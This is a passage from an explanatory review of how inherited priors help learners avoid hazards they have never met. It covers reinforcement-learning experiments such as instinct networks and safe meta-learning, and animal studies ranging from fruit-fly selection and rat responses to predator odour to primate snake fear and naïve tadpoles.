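| None | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Bonus for novelty | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Best from random search | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
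| Best from adaptive search | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Hand-designed, with events chosen for this puzzle | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The searched rewards clearly helped on the new puzzle, but much less than a reward specific to its key and locked door. The puzzle has several doors, and the agent receives either searched reward only for the first door it operates. Metoyer suggests that agents may use up this reward before they reach the locked door, though the study didn't test this.

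How much a reward helps also depends on the learner, as the definition of an optimal reward implies. In the hungry-thirsty world, a reward of 1 for eating and 0 otherwise did very poorly. Making hunger slightly unpleasant worked much better, presumably because it led Q-learners to explore, although both rewards rank every outcome in the same order. A search may therefore find a reward that makes up for a quirk of the learner it used. Zheng and colleagues' success with Q-learners shows that some learned rewards also help other learners, but Metoyer's results come from a single learner with one group of settings.

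Changing what a learner can do may be more damaging than changing how it learns. Metoyer gave new learners one extra action, which set all four needs to zero. Taking it at the start of an episode gave a reward of 0.64, as much as the needs could provide in the entire episode. Average success on one of the original puzzles fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that learners without any built-in needs had reached in separate runs. The search had not included this action, so it could not have selected against rewards that made the action attractive.

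## Machine-learning tests of inherited hazard avoidance

An inherited reward can't guide a newborn's moves until the newborn has received some reward. A network that corrects the moves directly could protect the newborn from its first step onward. Grbic and Risi evolved such a network, which they call an instinct network, and other researchers have since tried different ways of giving a learner knowledge of hazards in advance.

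The experiments differ in how new the hazards are in the final test. On the plateau, the easiest test would move the berries and leave the cliffs in place, so a forager has to avoid a *familiar hazard* while learning a new goal. The forager could pass by memorising which squares to avoid. If the cliffs move too, it has to recognise a *new example of a known kind* of hazard. The hardest test would add a *new kind* of hazard, such as hot springs on a plateau where the forager's ancestors met only cliffs.

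### How an instinct network changes a move

Grbic and Risi's agent starts in the centre of a square that contains four hazardous areas. It has to reach one of four goals, which it can't see. It senses its own position and, through eight range-finders, how close the hazards are. It works out each move in three steps:

1. The policy network outputs a move, and random noise changes it into an exploratory move, a_p.
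2. The instinct network receives the same inputs. It outputs a move of its own, a_i, and a suppression signal, s, between 0 and 1.
3. The agent makes the move s · a_p + (1 − s) · a_i.

The agent combines the policy's move with the instinct network's separately for the horizontal and vertical parts. Suppose the policy's move is 0.08 to the east, towards a hazard, while the instinct network outputs 0.06 to the west and a suppression signal of 0.25. The agent then moves 0.25 × 0.08 − 0.75 × 0.06 = −0.025, a small step to the west. The suppression signal also reduces the noise to a quarter of its size, which starting values in a table can't do.

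Only the policy network learns during life. In each generation, an agent explores for 2,000 steps per goal, updates its policy, and then makes one attempt without noise. At each step, its reward is the negative of its distance from the goal, minus another 10 if it is in a hazard. A genome's fitness combines the reward from the final attempts with the penalties from exploration, so mistakes made during learning lower fitness. The genetic algorithm adjusts the instinct network and the policy's starting weights, noise and learning rate. As in the Baldwinian searches, offspring don't inherit what their parents learned.

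The penalty gives this search far more information than a rare death would. Two steps in a hazard lower an agent's score more than standing still for a full 20-step attempt, which would score about −12.7. In one evolutionary run that Grbic and Risi describe, the agents began avoiding the hazards early but reached the goals only in later generations.

The designer also had to supply the penalty for hitting a hazard. Every step away from the goal has a negative reward, so if hazards only ended the attempt, an agent would score better by dying early than by exploring for all 20 steps. A forager whose fitness is the number of berries it eats doesn't have this problem.

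### Where the safety came from

Grbic and Risi tested the evolved agents on the same four goals. Each agent gathered about 4,000 steps of experience and then updated its policy once. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions. A violation is a step inside a hazard, and a distance score closer to zero is better.

| Agent | Violations | Distance score |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy and instinct | 0.05 | −3.9 |
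| Policy evolved without an instinct | 0.03 | −11.3 |
| Evolved policy with its instinct removed | 8.6 | −8.2 |
| Random policy with the evolved instinct | 33.4 | −13.7 |
| Learning from scratch | 75.9 | −13.3 |

The full system's agents almost never entered a hazard while exploring, before they had updated their policies. They had not yet learned anything, so this is good evidence that they inherited the avoidance.

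Agents that evolved without an instinct network had just as few violations as those with one, but they often failed to reach the goals. Their average distance score was only slightly better than the −12.7 for standing still, and it varied widely between repetitions. Agents with the instinct network could avoid the hazards and still learn to reach the goals.

Grbic and Risi write that the instinct network alone can steer an agent with a random policy away from hazards. It reduced violations by 56%, from 75.9 to 33.4, but that is still over 600 times the full system's 0.05. The evolved policy without its instinct reduced them by 89%. If the two networks had worked independently, about 3.8 violations would have remained (75.9 × 0.44 × 0.11). The full system had far fewer, so its safety came from two networks that had evolved to work together. In a later paper, Grbic and Risi say that the instinct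 had evolved to expect the policy's behaviour around hazards.

Part of the difference may come from how much the agents moved rather than from what they inherited about hazards. Removing the instinct network also removes the suppression of noise, so the agent moves more erratically. The random policy used the noise level from the start of evolution, whereas evolution could adjust the evolved policy's noise level.

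The hazards also stayed in the same places throughout evolution and testing. Both networks received the agent's coordinates, so they may have evolved to avoid particular places without using the range-finders. The experiment therefore shows that evolution can prepare an individual for hazards that its ancestors faced but it has never met, though not that the agents would recognise a hazard in a new place.

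### Moving an instinct to new tasks

*Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (Grbic and Risi, 2021) moved the hazards and replaced the computationally intensive evolutionary search with ordinary reinforcement learning on a single task where mistakes were acceptable. The instinct therefore came from training in a simulator rather than from selection across lifetimes, but the new learner still received it before its first step.

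They used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with circular hazard zones that a robot can cross at a cost. They first trained a policy to reach goals with no hazards present. They then froze that policy, placed 24 hazards in its way and trained an instinct network to correct it. Because the instinct would later have to work with a different policy, it received the policy's intended move as an extra input. Its reward was

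r = (1 − 100h) · m · 15 · g

where h is 1 inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere, m is the share of control left to the policy, and g is the progress made towards the goal. If the policy has full control and makes progress of 0.01, the instinct network receives 0.15 outside a hazard and −14.85 inside one. If the instinct takes over 90% of the control, these rewards shrink to 0.015 and −1.485. The instinct therefore does best to leave the policy alone where it is safe and take over where it isn't. Grbic and Risi found the constants 100 and 15 by trying different values, because an instinct that is too strict prevents the policy from learning.

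They then gave the instinct to agents with random policies in two new tasks. In one, the agent had to press buttons among eight randomly placed hazards. In the other, it had to cross a grid of 20 hazards and push a box to a target. These agents had far fewer collisions than agents without an instinct, including those whose policies had already been trained among hazards, and learned the tasks about as well. The hazards triggered the same sensors as before, so the tasks didn't test whether the instinct would work on new kinds of hazard.

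The protection was incomplete. In the button task, the median number of collisions was 608 over a training run of about 64,500 episodes, or roughly one collision per 106 episodes. That may be acceptable if a collision only scratches a robot. If even a small fraction of collisions were fatal, a typical agent would die before finishing its training.

### Actions that were bad in every earlier task

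A learner can also build a danger prior from its own experience. *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues, 2019) starts with an agent that has already learned several tasks in the same surroundings, such as walking to four different places in a building. If an action, such as walking into a wall, was much worse than the best alternative in every one of these tasks, it is probably bad whatever the next task is.

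Suppose bumping into a wall gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent where it was, the best action there has a value of 0.5, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. The value of bumping is then −1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = −0.525. Karimpanal and colleagues measure how bad an action is by its shortfall relative to the best value, which here is 1.025/0.5, or 2.05. They average this over the earlier tasks, multiply it by a measure of how well the tasks agree, and select the action if the result exceeds a threshold (0.35 in this environment). They then work backwards from the values to the reward that must have produced them:

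−0.525 − 0.95 × 0.5 = −1

This is the penalty the designer originally set for hitting walls. The method therefore doesn't need a list of hazards, but it does need a penalty and an agent that has survived many collisions.

The agent uses these recovered rewards to learn a separate set of values, the prior. When it explores a new task, it rejects 95% of the random actions that the prior rates below average. Karimpanal and colleagues derive a formula for how much this reduces unsafe exploration. If one of four actions is unsafe and the prior always identifies it, the chance of an unsafe exploratory move falls to 5% of what it was. If the prior misses one unsafe action in ten, the chance falls only to 18%.

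The prior reduced collisions in a grid of rooms and in Safety Gym, and reduced steps into water on a small island. In Safety Gym, another method that received the hazard signal directly was much safer but learned the task poorly.

Karimpanal and colleagues also changed the layout of the rooms. When they added or removed some obstacles, the old prior was a useful starting point for learning a new one. When they shifted most obstacles two squares up and to the right, the old prior was slightly worse than starting from scratch. They measured errors in the prior's predictions, not collisions. The failure makes sense because the prior in this environment is a table of locations and actions, so it can't account for an obstacle that has moved.

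### Fear when death gives no signal

In all these experiments, the agent receives a penalty each time it enters a hazard. Sanchez removed the penalty, so the episode ends when the agent enters the fatal part of the simulated street.

The experimenters instead supplied labelled sequences of three images, 38 showing an agent approaching the fatal state and 38 showing it moving elsewhere. To make the dangerous sequences, they started an agent somewhere safe and steered it to the fatal state within three actions. A memory network learns to tell the two kinds of sequence apart. During the task, it compares the agent's last three views with the stored examples and estimates the probability that the agent is approaching danger. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the agent receives a negative reward.

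Sanchez compares the examples to warnings from a parent, so the study is closer to social learning than to an evolved aversion. Someone must already know which approaches are fatal. The agent also runs for 1,000 episodes of at most 150 steps each, and it keeps what it has learned when it restarts after a death.

Sanchez reports the average episode length rather than the number of deaths. If episodes last 115 steps on average and none can exceed 150, at least 23% must have ended early. An episode can also end early when an agent reaches the goal, but the agents' rewards were too low for them to have reached it quickly very often.

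| Fear | Average episode (steps) | Minimum early endings per 1,000 episodes | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 233 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.25 | 129 | 142 | 0.057 |
| Threshold 0.60 | 135 | 97 | 0.026 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 108 | 280 | 0.082 |
| Single images instead of sequences | 61 | 595 | 0.028 |

The higher the threshold, the more closely something must resemble the dangerous examples to be punished. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.95 shortened the average episode by 21 steps but increased the highest reward, which fits Sanchez's account of a trade-off between caution and reaching the goal. The middle threshold had the longest episodes and the lowest reward of the three, which doesn't fit a simple trade-off. At 0.95, agents survived no longer than agents without fear.

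The evidence about reaching the goal is limited. The average reward was at most 0.001 with every kind of fear, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that relied on a predefined optimal policy.

Fear based on single images made matters worse. It punished the agent almost constantly, so, as Sanchez explains, the agent's best option was to end the episode and stop the punishment. A search that scored agents by what they achieved over a lifetime would tend to discard such a fear, but a designer who builds the fear by hand has to notice the problem.

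### Unseen tasks and unseen hazards

Several recent studies use *meta-learning*, in which an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one, and also require the agent to stay safe while adapting. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, train one policy to collect reward and another to stay safe. Another network estimates the probability that the agent will never break a safety rule if it takes a given action and then follows the safe policy. When this probability is too low, the safe policy takes over, much as an instinct network would.

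The estimate depends on the agent's beliefs about its task as well as its physical situation, so an agent that is unsure of its task may need to be more careful than one that is sure, even in the same place. In the main test, a simulated cheetah was given a target speed between 0 and 3 but had to stay at or below 1.5. It trained on 100 target speeds and was then tested on 30 others. Li and colleagues report almost no violations, even when the target was above the limit and the cheetah had to give up reward to stay safe. But the speed limit never changed, so the test only measured whether the cheetah could avoid a familiar hazard while pursuing a new goal.

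Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, prove a safety guarantee for tasks the agent has never seen. During simulated training, the agent finds one policy that is safe in every task and a set of policies that each do well in some tasks. In a new task, it starts with the safe policy, then gradually uses a promising candidate from the set more as the results match its predictions.

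The guarantee assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks and that a single policy is safe in all of them. It therefore does not cover problems like "Heaven or Hell", in which no action is safe in both possible worlds. Ni and Kamgarpour find that training offers little benefit if the tasks vary widely in many respects.

Their definition of safety also suits repeated minor harm better than death. A policy counts as safe if its average safety score is high enough. The agent mixes two policies by picking one at random for each episode and following it throughout. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the safe policy scores 1 and the worst possible score is −10. If we ignore small estimation errors, the first mixture uses the untested candidate in about one episode in 21. The average remains acceptable even if the candidate is as bad as possible, but an agent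 with one life could die the first time it tried it.

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent on new examples of a known kind of hazard. The agent adapts by taking its past experience as input, without changing its network's weights. In one task it has to find a goal on a grid of 81 squares with 25 obstacles. The obstacles are mostly near the centre during training and mostly near the edge in the test, so the agent can't rely on the old positions.

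The agent collided less and reached the goal more often as it gained experience of a new grid. It also adjusted to a user-set limit on collisions. With a higher limit, it explored less cautiously and collected more reward, and it kept nearly all episodes within the limit. But the agent sees only its own position, so it can find obstacles only by hitting them. It carried over from training an efficient way of learning from collisions, which would be useless if the first collision were fatal.

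### Evolved warning signals

Maass, Janzen and colleagues (2026) come closer to an evolved aversion in *Evolving Afferent Architectures*. They simulate the knee of a bricklayer who chooses how hard to work over several decades. An outer search evolves 64 sensors that respond to mechanical stress, strain and shear. Their combined output, a warning signal between 0 and 1, reduces the learner's reward, as pain might. The search keeps the sensor settings that lead to good work with little damage after learning.

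The learner scored 0.166 on its task with evolved sensors and 0.012 with hand-designed ones. Maass and colleagues also subtracted the actual damage from both the reward and the fitness, so the learner didn't depend on the evolved warning alone. They tested the system on a healthy knee, one with a torn ligament and one with an overloaded meniscus. All three conditions had been part of the evolutionary search.

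One part of their system predicts how a healthy knee would move and gives a warning when the actual movement differs, so it could in principle respond to a new kind of danger. Like the penalty that Sorg compared to anxiety, it needs no specific cue for each danger. Without it, the simulated knee accumulated 4.01 units of damage, compared with −0.045 for the full system. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the model defines damage as never falling below zero, yet the second figure is negative.

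To test this idea, a researcher could leave one injury out of the evolutionary search and see whether the evolved system still limits damage from that injury. On the plateau, this would mean evolving foragers among cliffs and then adding hot springs. Foragers that avoid whatever they can't predict might stay away from the springs, but they would also avoid harmless new things. None of these studies tests an agent on a kind of hazard absent from its training.

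### Catastrophes during training

An agent that looks safe in its final test may owe that safety to many earlier accidents. Most of these studies don't report the number.

| Study | Hazard encounters before the test | Hazard encounters in the test | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grbic and Risi, evolved instinct | Not reported | 0.05 per agent | Nothing new to the lineage |
| Grbic and Risi, transferred instinct | Not reported | Median of 608 per run on the button task | Tasks and hazard positions |
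| Karimpanal and colleagues | Not reported, in three or four earlier tasks | Fewer than without the prior | Goal |
| Sanchez | 38 staged approaches | At least 97 to 280 early endings per 1,000 episodes with image sequences | Nothing beyond the agent's starting position |
| Li and colleagues | Not reported | Almost none | Target speed |
| Moeini and colleagues | Not reported | Mostly within the user's limit | Goal and hazard positions |

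Evolving the instinct takes 3.84 million steps per generation (480 × 4 × 2,000). If the first generation entered hazards as often per step as the agents that learned from scratch, it would have had roughly 73,000 violations. The transferred instinct trained for about 64 million steps among its 24 hazards, with a policy that Grbic and Risi chose because it would often run into them.

An outer search can continue when individual agents die, so Grbic and Risi's evolutionary search could in principle work with fatal hazards if its fitness measure rewarded staying alive. The transferred instinct and Karimpanal and colleagues' prior come from learners that had to survive their mistakes or restart with their memories intact.

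## Animals that avoid dangers they have never met

Natural selection continues when individuals die, but biologists usually see only its results, in animals whose ancestors faced an unknown mixture of dangers. To show that an aversion is innate, biologists have to rule out learning. They can do this most convincingly if they also controlled what happened to the ancestors, which is practical only in animals that breed fast.

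### Selection in fruit flies

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, let fruit flies lay their eggs on a jelly made with orange juice or one made with pineapple juice. In each generation, 150 flies from each line spent nine hours in a dark cage with both. In some lines, the experimenters bred the next generation only from 250 eggs laid on orange in the last three hours. In others, they used only eggs laid on pineapple. In control lines, they alternated between orange and pineapple each generation.

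Laying eggs on the wrong jelly resembled a catastrophe in that the fly couldn't learn from it. The eggs left no descendants, but nothing unpleasant happened to the fly, and it couldn't notice the loss. All the larvae grew up on the same cornmeal food, so they couldn't get used to either juice by eating it.

The original flies laid 58% of their eggs on orange. After 23 generations, the lines selected for orange laid significantly more of their eggs there than the controls, which had hardly changed. The difference was still significant after 46 generations. Selection therefore produced an inherited preference through losses that no individual experienced. But the selection was very strong, since the flies laid about 42% of their eggs on the wrong jelly at the start, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether selection would have the same effect for a danger that kills one individual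 in 1,000.

Selection for pineapple hardly worked. After 46 generations, the selected lines laid 41% to 43% of their eggs on pineapple, compared with 40% for the controls.

Mery and Kawecki also gave some lines an opportunity to learn. For the first three hours they added bitter quinine to the wrong jelly. A fly that remembered which jelly had tasted bitter would lay more of its later eggs on the right one. When they tested these lines without quinine, the ones selected for pineapple laid 45% to 52% of their eggs on it, more than the lines that had evolved without learning. Among lines selected for orange, however, those that had evolved with learning had a weaker innate preference than those that had evolved without it.

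Learning therefore helped an innate preference for pineapple evolve, as the Baldwin effect would predict, and held back one for orange, as the hiding effect would predict. The evidence for the pineapple result is weaker. An accidental insecticide poisoning at generation 27 killed off 14 of the 39 lines, leaving four in each pineapple group. The difference between those groups was statistically clear at generation 23, but at generation 46 it was clear only when Mery and Kawecki combined two test periods. They also can't say why pineapple and orange differed. They suggest, among other explanations, that flies tend to lay where other flies have laid, which could have hidden an individual's liking for pineapple until learning moved the whole group.

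Other experiments show that how an aversion evolves can depend on the choices the animals have. In *Choice alters Drosophila oviposition site preference on menthol* (Abed-Vieillard, Cortot and colleagues, 2013), flies that could choose whether to use menthol-rich food became less averse to menthol within 12 generations, while flies forced to live on it stayed averse, possibly because an aversion can't affect where a fly lays its eggs if there is only one place to lay them. *Are Drosophila preferences for yeasts stable or contextual?* describes flies that, after six months of selection, came to like a yeast they had slightly disliked, while control lines didn't change. Selection can also fail, and *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* reports no change in how well flies learned about smells.

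A preference in inexperienced flies could come from an inherited reward, such as a dislike of the taste of pineapple, or from an inherited tendency to land on orange. In *The Effects of Overshadowing in Drosophila melanogaster with Experimentally Evolved Preference*, Lee (2022) studied how flies with an evolved preference learn when two cues occur together before something bad. In overshadowing, animals learn mostly about the more noticeable cue. Lee found that the flies' evolved bias affected what they learned. A reflex that only steered flies towards orange would not be expected to affect learning, so the inherited change probably affected more than the flies' first movement.

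### A smell that carnivores share

Laboratory rats grow up without ever meeting a predator, so they can be used to test whether an aversion to predators is inherited. Ferrero, Lemon and colleagues (2011), in *Detection and avoidance of a carnivore odor by prey*, found a compound called 2-phenylethylamine in bobcat urine and then measured it in the urine of 38 mammal species. The concentration was above 2 micromoles per litre in 18 of the 19 carnivores and in none of the 19 other species. Lions had the highest concentration, at 340 micromoles per litre. 2-phenylethylamine is a very good cue if an inherited cue has to be common in dangerous encounters and rare in harmless ones.

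Ferrero and colleagues put different odours in one corner of a square arena and recorded where rats spent the next ten minutes. They also measured corticosterone, a stress hormone, in rats exposed to some of the odours.

| Odour | Time in that quarter of the arena | Stress hormone (ng per ml of blood plasma) |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 26.7% | 103 |
| Benzylamine | 29% | 130 |
| 2-phenylethylamine | 8.0% | 194 |
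| Lion urine | 5.2% | Not reported |
| Coyote urine | 4.6% | Not reported |

Rats avoid 2-phenylethylamine, a compound in lion urine. Ferrero and colleagues tested this in an enclosure with four parts, where a rat with no preference would spend a quarter of its time in each. The rats didn't avoid benzylamine, a very similar molecule that was just as unfamiliar to them, so they were not simply avoiding a strange chemical smell. When the researchers used an enzyme to remove 2-phenylethylamine from diluted lion urine, the rats no longer clearly avoided the urine. When the researchers put the compound back, the rats avoided the urine again.

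Mice also avoid the compound, but mice that lack the gene for one smell receptor that responds to it show no aversion to predator urine. This shows that the aversion depends on the receptor, but not that it is innate, because a mouse would also need the receptor to learn to avoid the smell. The evidence that the aversion is innate comes from how the animals were raised.

Ferrero and colleagues suggest that a compound shared by many carnivores would let prey avoid predators that are new to their species. Their result with coyote urine may be an example, because coyotes live only in the Americas and rats arrived there on European ships a few centuries ago. Coyotes were new to the rats' lineage but, like the quarry on the foragers' plateau, they carried a cue that the lineage had met before.

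Both the cue and the response are imperfect. In *The olfactory hole-board test in rats*, rats avoided urine from a puma and from a mona monkey, but not from an elk. Monkeys are omnivores, so avoiding them may be useful or a false alarm. Rodent species also respond differently to the same smell. *Fear effects on bank voles* (2022) reports that 2-phenylethylamine repelled voles more than any other compound tested, but that a compound from fox droppings attracted them, although other experimenters use it to frighten rats and mice.

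### Red and yellow rings

A coral snake's bite can kill a bird before it learns to avoid the snake. For *Innate Recognition of Coral Snake Pattern by a Possible Avian Predator*, Smith (1975) raised motmots by hand. Motmots are birds of the American tropics, some of which share their range with coral snakes. The hand-raised birds had never seen a snake, but they avoided a pattern of red and yellow rings. They readily attacked green and blue rings, as well as red and yellow stripes.

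All three patterns were new to the birds, so a general fear of new things can't explain the difference. A dislike of rings or of the two colours can't explain it either, because the birds attacked patterns that had only the rings or only the colours. They must have inherited a response to the combination, since they are unlikely to have learned it.

Wild predators show the same avoidance, but the evidence that they do so without learning is weaker. The University of Texas at Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001) describes a field test of harmless snakes that look like coral snakes. Karin Pfennig, one of the biologists quoted there, expected the resemblance to protect them only where coral snakes live, since elsewhere predators could attack ringed snakes without being killed. The test confirmed this. But predators in places without coral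 snakes could also have learned that ringed snakes are good food by eating the harmless ones. The hand-reared motmots do show that at least one kind of bird can inherit the avoidance.

Birds don't avoid every warning pattern from the start. Thompson and Portugal (2025), in *Don't You Know That I'm Toxic?*, pinned 2,400 pastry caterpillars to trees in England, half of them green and half black with yellow stripes. While both kinds tasted good, wild birds showed no clear preference between them. After the researchers added quinine to the striped caterpillars, the birds attacked them significantly less than the green ones.

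Samuelson and Swinkels's argument would predict the contrast between the two patterns. A bird can survive tasting a bitter caterpillar and learn to avoid others, but it may not survive its first encounter with a coral snake. Two examples can't establish a rule, though, because blue tits and motmots live on different continents and differ in many ways other than the deadliness of their prey.

### Evaluation or reflex

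A motmot that keeps away from a ringed pattern might dislike the sight of it, or the sight might trigger an inherited movement. *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* (Evans, Stempel and colleagues, 2019) reviews what biologists know about this difference. Some escapes are close to pure reflexes. When a fish detects a threat, a large nerve cell called the Mauthner cell triggers a sudden turn of the body within milliseconds.

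Most escapes are more flexible. A mouse that sees a dark shape expanding overhead, as if something were diving at it, usually runs to shelter, but it tends to freeze if it knows there is no shelter within reach. Because the same sight can lead to either response, the mouse must have inherited a way of recognising the threat and not just one movement. Even reflex-like escapes depend on the animal's state. For example, hungry crayfish flip their tails less often in response to a moving shadow.

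Animals also quickly stop fleeing from a threatening sight if they see it repeatedly and nothing bad follows. This looks like an inherited starting value fading, though Evans and colleagues point out that behaviour alone often can't show whether the animal has stopped seeing a threat or only stopped acting on it.

According to *Are single odorous components of a predator sufficient to elicit defensive behaviors*, rats and mice that carry the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* become attracted to the smell of cat urine, which helps the parasite reach its next host. The infected rodents must still detect the smell to be attracted to it, so the infection apparently changes how they evaluate it.

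A more direct test for an inherited reward is whether the cue can teach the animal to avoid something else. Chivers, Al-Batati and colleagues (2012), in *The effect of turbidity on recognition and generalization of predators and non-predators*, used an alarm chemical from the damaged skin of minnows. Their minnows came from a pond without trout or perch and at first did not react to the sight of either. Each minnow then spent one minute in view of a predatory fish while the experimenters added the alarm chemical to its water. The next day, minnows that had seen a perch reacted to perch but not to trout.

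The alarm chemical acted as a negative primary reward, much like the warning call in the model by Lind and colleagues. A minnow can learn this way only if another minnow is injured close enough for it to smell the chemical. Ferrero and colleagues did not run the equivalent test of whether rats would keep avoiding a place where they had smelled 2-phenylethylamine. The rise in stress hormone suggests that the smell does more than trigger a movement, but it doesn't show that rats learn from the smell.

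### Learning some dangers more easily than others

An animal can also inherit a bias in what it learns. In 1966, the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water and set up a light and a noise that came on whenever the rats drank. They used radiation or a toxin to make some of the rats ill, and gave others electric shocks. The rats that had been ill later avoided the flavour but still drank when the light and noise returned. The rats that had received shocks did the opposite.

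Every rat had experienced the flavour, the light and the noise together, so all three were equally good predictors. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* treats the result as an example of prepared learning, in which selection has tuned the learner to connections that are likely in nature. Food is a far more likely cause of stomach illness than a flash of light is.

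These rats had no inborn dislike of the flavour. They had to become ill first, so the bias could protect them only from a poison they had already survived. The experiment also does not show where the bias came from. The rats had been eating all their lives and might have learned from ordinary meals that tastes, and not lights, are linked to what happens in the stomach.

Fruit flies are useful here too, because experimenters can control their ancestors' experience. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009), in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory*, bred flies in artificial worlds for 40 generations. According to *“Prepared learning” in bats* (2016), each world had two egg-laying sites that differed in both smell and colour, and quinine marked the one to avoid. Smell was the better guide to which site to avoid later in some worlds, and colour was in others. The flies evolved to learn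 better about whichever cue had been more reliable in their world. A cue's reliability over many generations can therefore be enough to produce a bias like the one in Garcia and Koelling's rats.

Monkeys provide the best-known example of preparedness for a deadly danger. Rhesus monkeys that grew up in the wild are usually very afraid of snakes, while those raised in laboratories usually aren't. In experiments published in 1990, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed laboratory-raised monkeys edited films of another monkey. One group saw it react with terror to a toy snake and calmly to artificial flowers. For the other group, they swapped the objects, so the monkey seemed terrified of the flowers and calm near the snake. The first group became afraid of snakes but not flowers, and the second became afraid of neither.

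Both groups had watched the same kind of fear, so the films differed only in what appeared to cause it. Cook and Mineka also checked whether flowers were harder to notice on film. In a task with food rewards, monkeys learned equally well whether the clips that signalled food showed snakes or flowers.

The monkeys were not afraid of snakes until they had seen the films, so the result shows preparedness rather than a finished fear. Suppose the sight of a terrified companion has a value of −10, and an observer moves its value for a snake halfway towards this but its value for a flower only a twentieth of the way. If both values start at zero, one scene puts the snake at −5 and the flower at −0.5. A monkey alone in a forest that had never seen such a scene would have no protection from the first snake it met. In the simulations by Lindström and colleagues, by contrast, "preparedness" was a fixed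 bias that affected an agent's first choice.

This kind of preparedness can still protect a monkey from a fatal venomous bite, because the monkey can learn from another monkey's fear without being bitten. This works only if some monkeys are already afraid.

### Snakes, spiders and people

Many people fear snakes and spiders, including people who have never been near a dangerous one. Few have phobias about cars or electric sockets, although these injure far more people in rich countries. Since around 1970, psychologists, starting with Martin Seligman, have taken this as a sign that humans inherit a readiness to fear what threatened their ancestors. A fear of harmless snakes would fit this explanation, given Nesse's smoke-detector principle.

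Experimenters can't breed humans or raise them in isolation, so they study infants, who have had less time to learn. Stefanie Hoehl and colleagues, in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…* (2017), showed pictures to six-month-olds and measured their pupils, which widen when a person is aroused. The infants' pupils widened more for spiders than for flowers, and more for snakes than for fish. Six-month-olds are unlikely to have learned much from stories or warnings, so the result counts against a purely cultural explanation.

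But pupils widen with interest as well as fear, and a snake's long curved body or a spider's legs may simply hold an infant's attention. Cat Thrasher and Vanessa LoBue (2016) tested this by playing infants of six to nine months films of a snake or an elephant, with a happy or a frightened voice. Fear normally makes people startle more strongly. The infants who saw the snake and heard the frightened voice startled faster but less strongly, and their hearts beat more slowly, which is typical of close attention.

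An inherited bias in attention could still lead to fear, even without an inherited dislike. A child who looks longer at snakes than at other animals will have more chances to connect them with a parent's alarm. That would be a form of preparedness. In the terms of the forager example, selection would have affected what the child notices, and the child would have learned the evaluation from the parent.

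A rival explanation for the scarcity of car phobias is that safe experience alone could make cars harder to fear, whatever happened to people's ancestors. Chivers and colleagues describe experiments in which fish that had repeatedly met a predator or its smell without harm later failed to learn that it was dangerous. Minnows that had smelled trout once a day for six days did not learn to fear the smell from a single pairing with the alarm chemical. A child in a city rides in cars hundreds of times before ever seeing a crash, and may never have had an uneventful meeting with a snake. Many people still become afraid of driving after a serious accident.

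To separate the explanations, a researcher would need to compare snakes with something that was harmless to our ancestors but is just as unfamiliar and noticeable to the child, and just as disliked by the adults around them. Cook and Mineka could come close to this because they controlled what their monkeys had seen. The evidence from human infants supports an early bias towards snakes and spiders but doesn't show an innate fear of them.

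### When the aversion is missing or wrong

If selection produces innate aversions only under certain conditions, some animals should lack aversions they need. Albecker and Vance-Chalcraft (2015), in *Mismatched anti-predator behavioral responses in predator-naïve larval anurans*, tested southern leopard frog tadpoles hatched in the laboratory. They put groups of 20 tadpoles in tanks with one of six local predators. After 20 hours, newts had eaten 60% of the tadpoles and crayfish 55%, significantly more than the fish, spiders and dragonfly larvae.

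In other tanks, the predators sat in cages that let their scent through. The tadpoles hid from the two kinds of fish but behaved around newts and crayfish as if the cage were empty. All the caged predators had just eaten five tadpoles, so the smell of eaten tadpoles can't explain why the tadpoles responded only to the fish.

The fish may have killed fewer tadpoles because the tadpoles hid from them, but that does not explain why the tadpoles did not respond to the most effective predators. Fish are also rare in the temporary ponds where these frogs breed. Albecker and Vance-Chalcraft suggest that the response dates from a long shared history with fish, which can destroy nearly all the eggs or tadpoles in a permanent pond. Such a danger could favour caution even if it were rare, like the floods that drown whole families of birds.

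Tadpoles and newts at least live in the same region. Introduced predators are even harder for prey to recognise, because selection has had no chance to act. Albecker and Vance-Chalcraft mention numerous cases in which an introduced predator devastated amphibian populations that did not recognise it. The brown tree snake reached the Pacific island of Guam around the time of the Second World War and wiped out most of the native forest birds. The birds' nests were also easy to reach, so a lack of fear was probably only part of the reason.

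Animals can sometimes extend a learned fear to a new predator that resembles a known one. Chivers and colleagues recount an experiment in which Tammar wallabies had to be taught to fear a fox, but then also responded to a cat, though not to a goat.

Animals can also lose an aversion that their ancestors had. In 2003, conservationists moved northern quolls, small Australian marsupial carnivores, to an island without predators to save them from poisonous cane toads. Chris Jolly, Jonathan Webb and Ben Phillips reported in *The perils of paradise* (2018) that after 13 generations there, island quolls no longer avoided the scent of cats or dingoes. Mainland quolls avoided both scents, as did their captive-born young, which had never met either predator.

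To fall from 99% of a population to 1% in 13 generations, wary quolls would have to leave only about half as many offspring as the others in every generation. The food they miss through unnecessary caution is unlikely to reduce their breeding that much. The island's founders may, by chance, have included few wary animals. Alternatively, part of the aversion may pass from mothers to young non-genetically, in which case the captive-born quolls are weaker evidence for an innate aversion than they seem.

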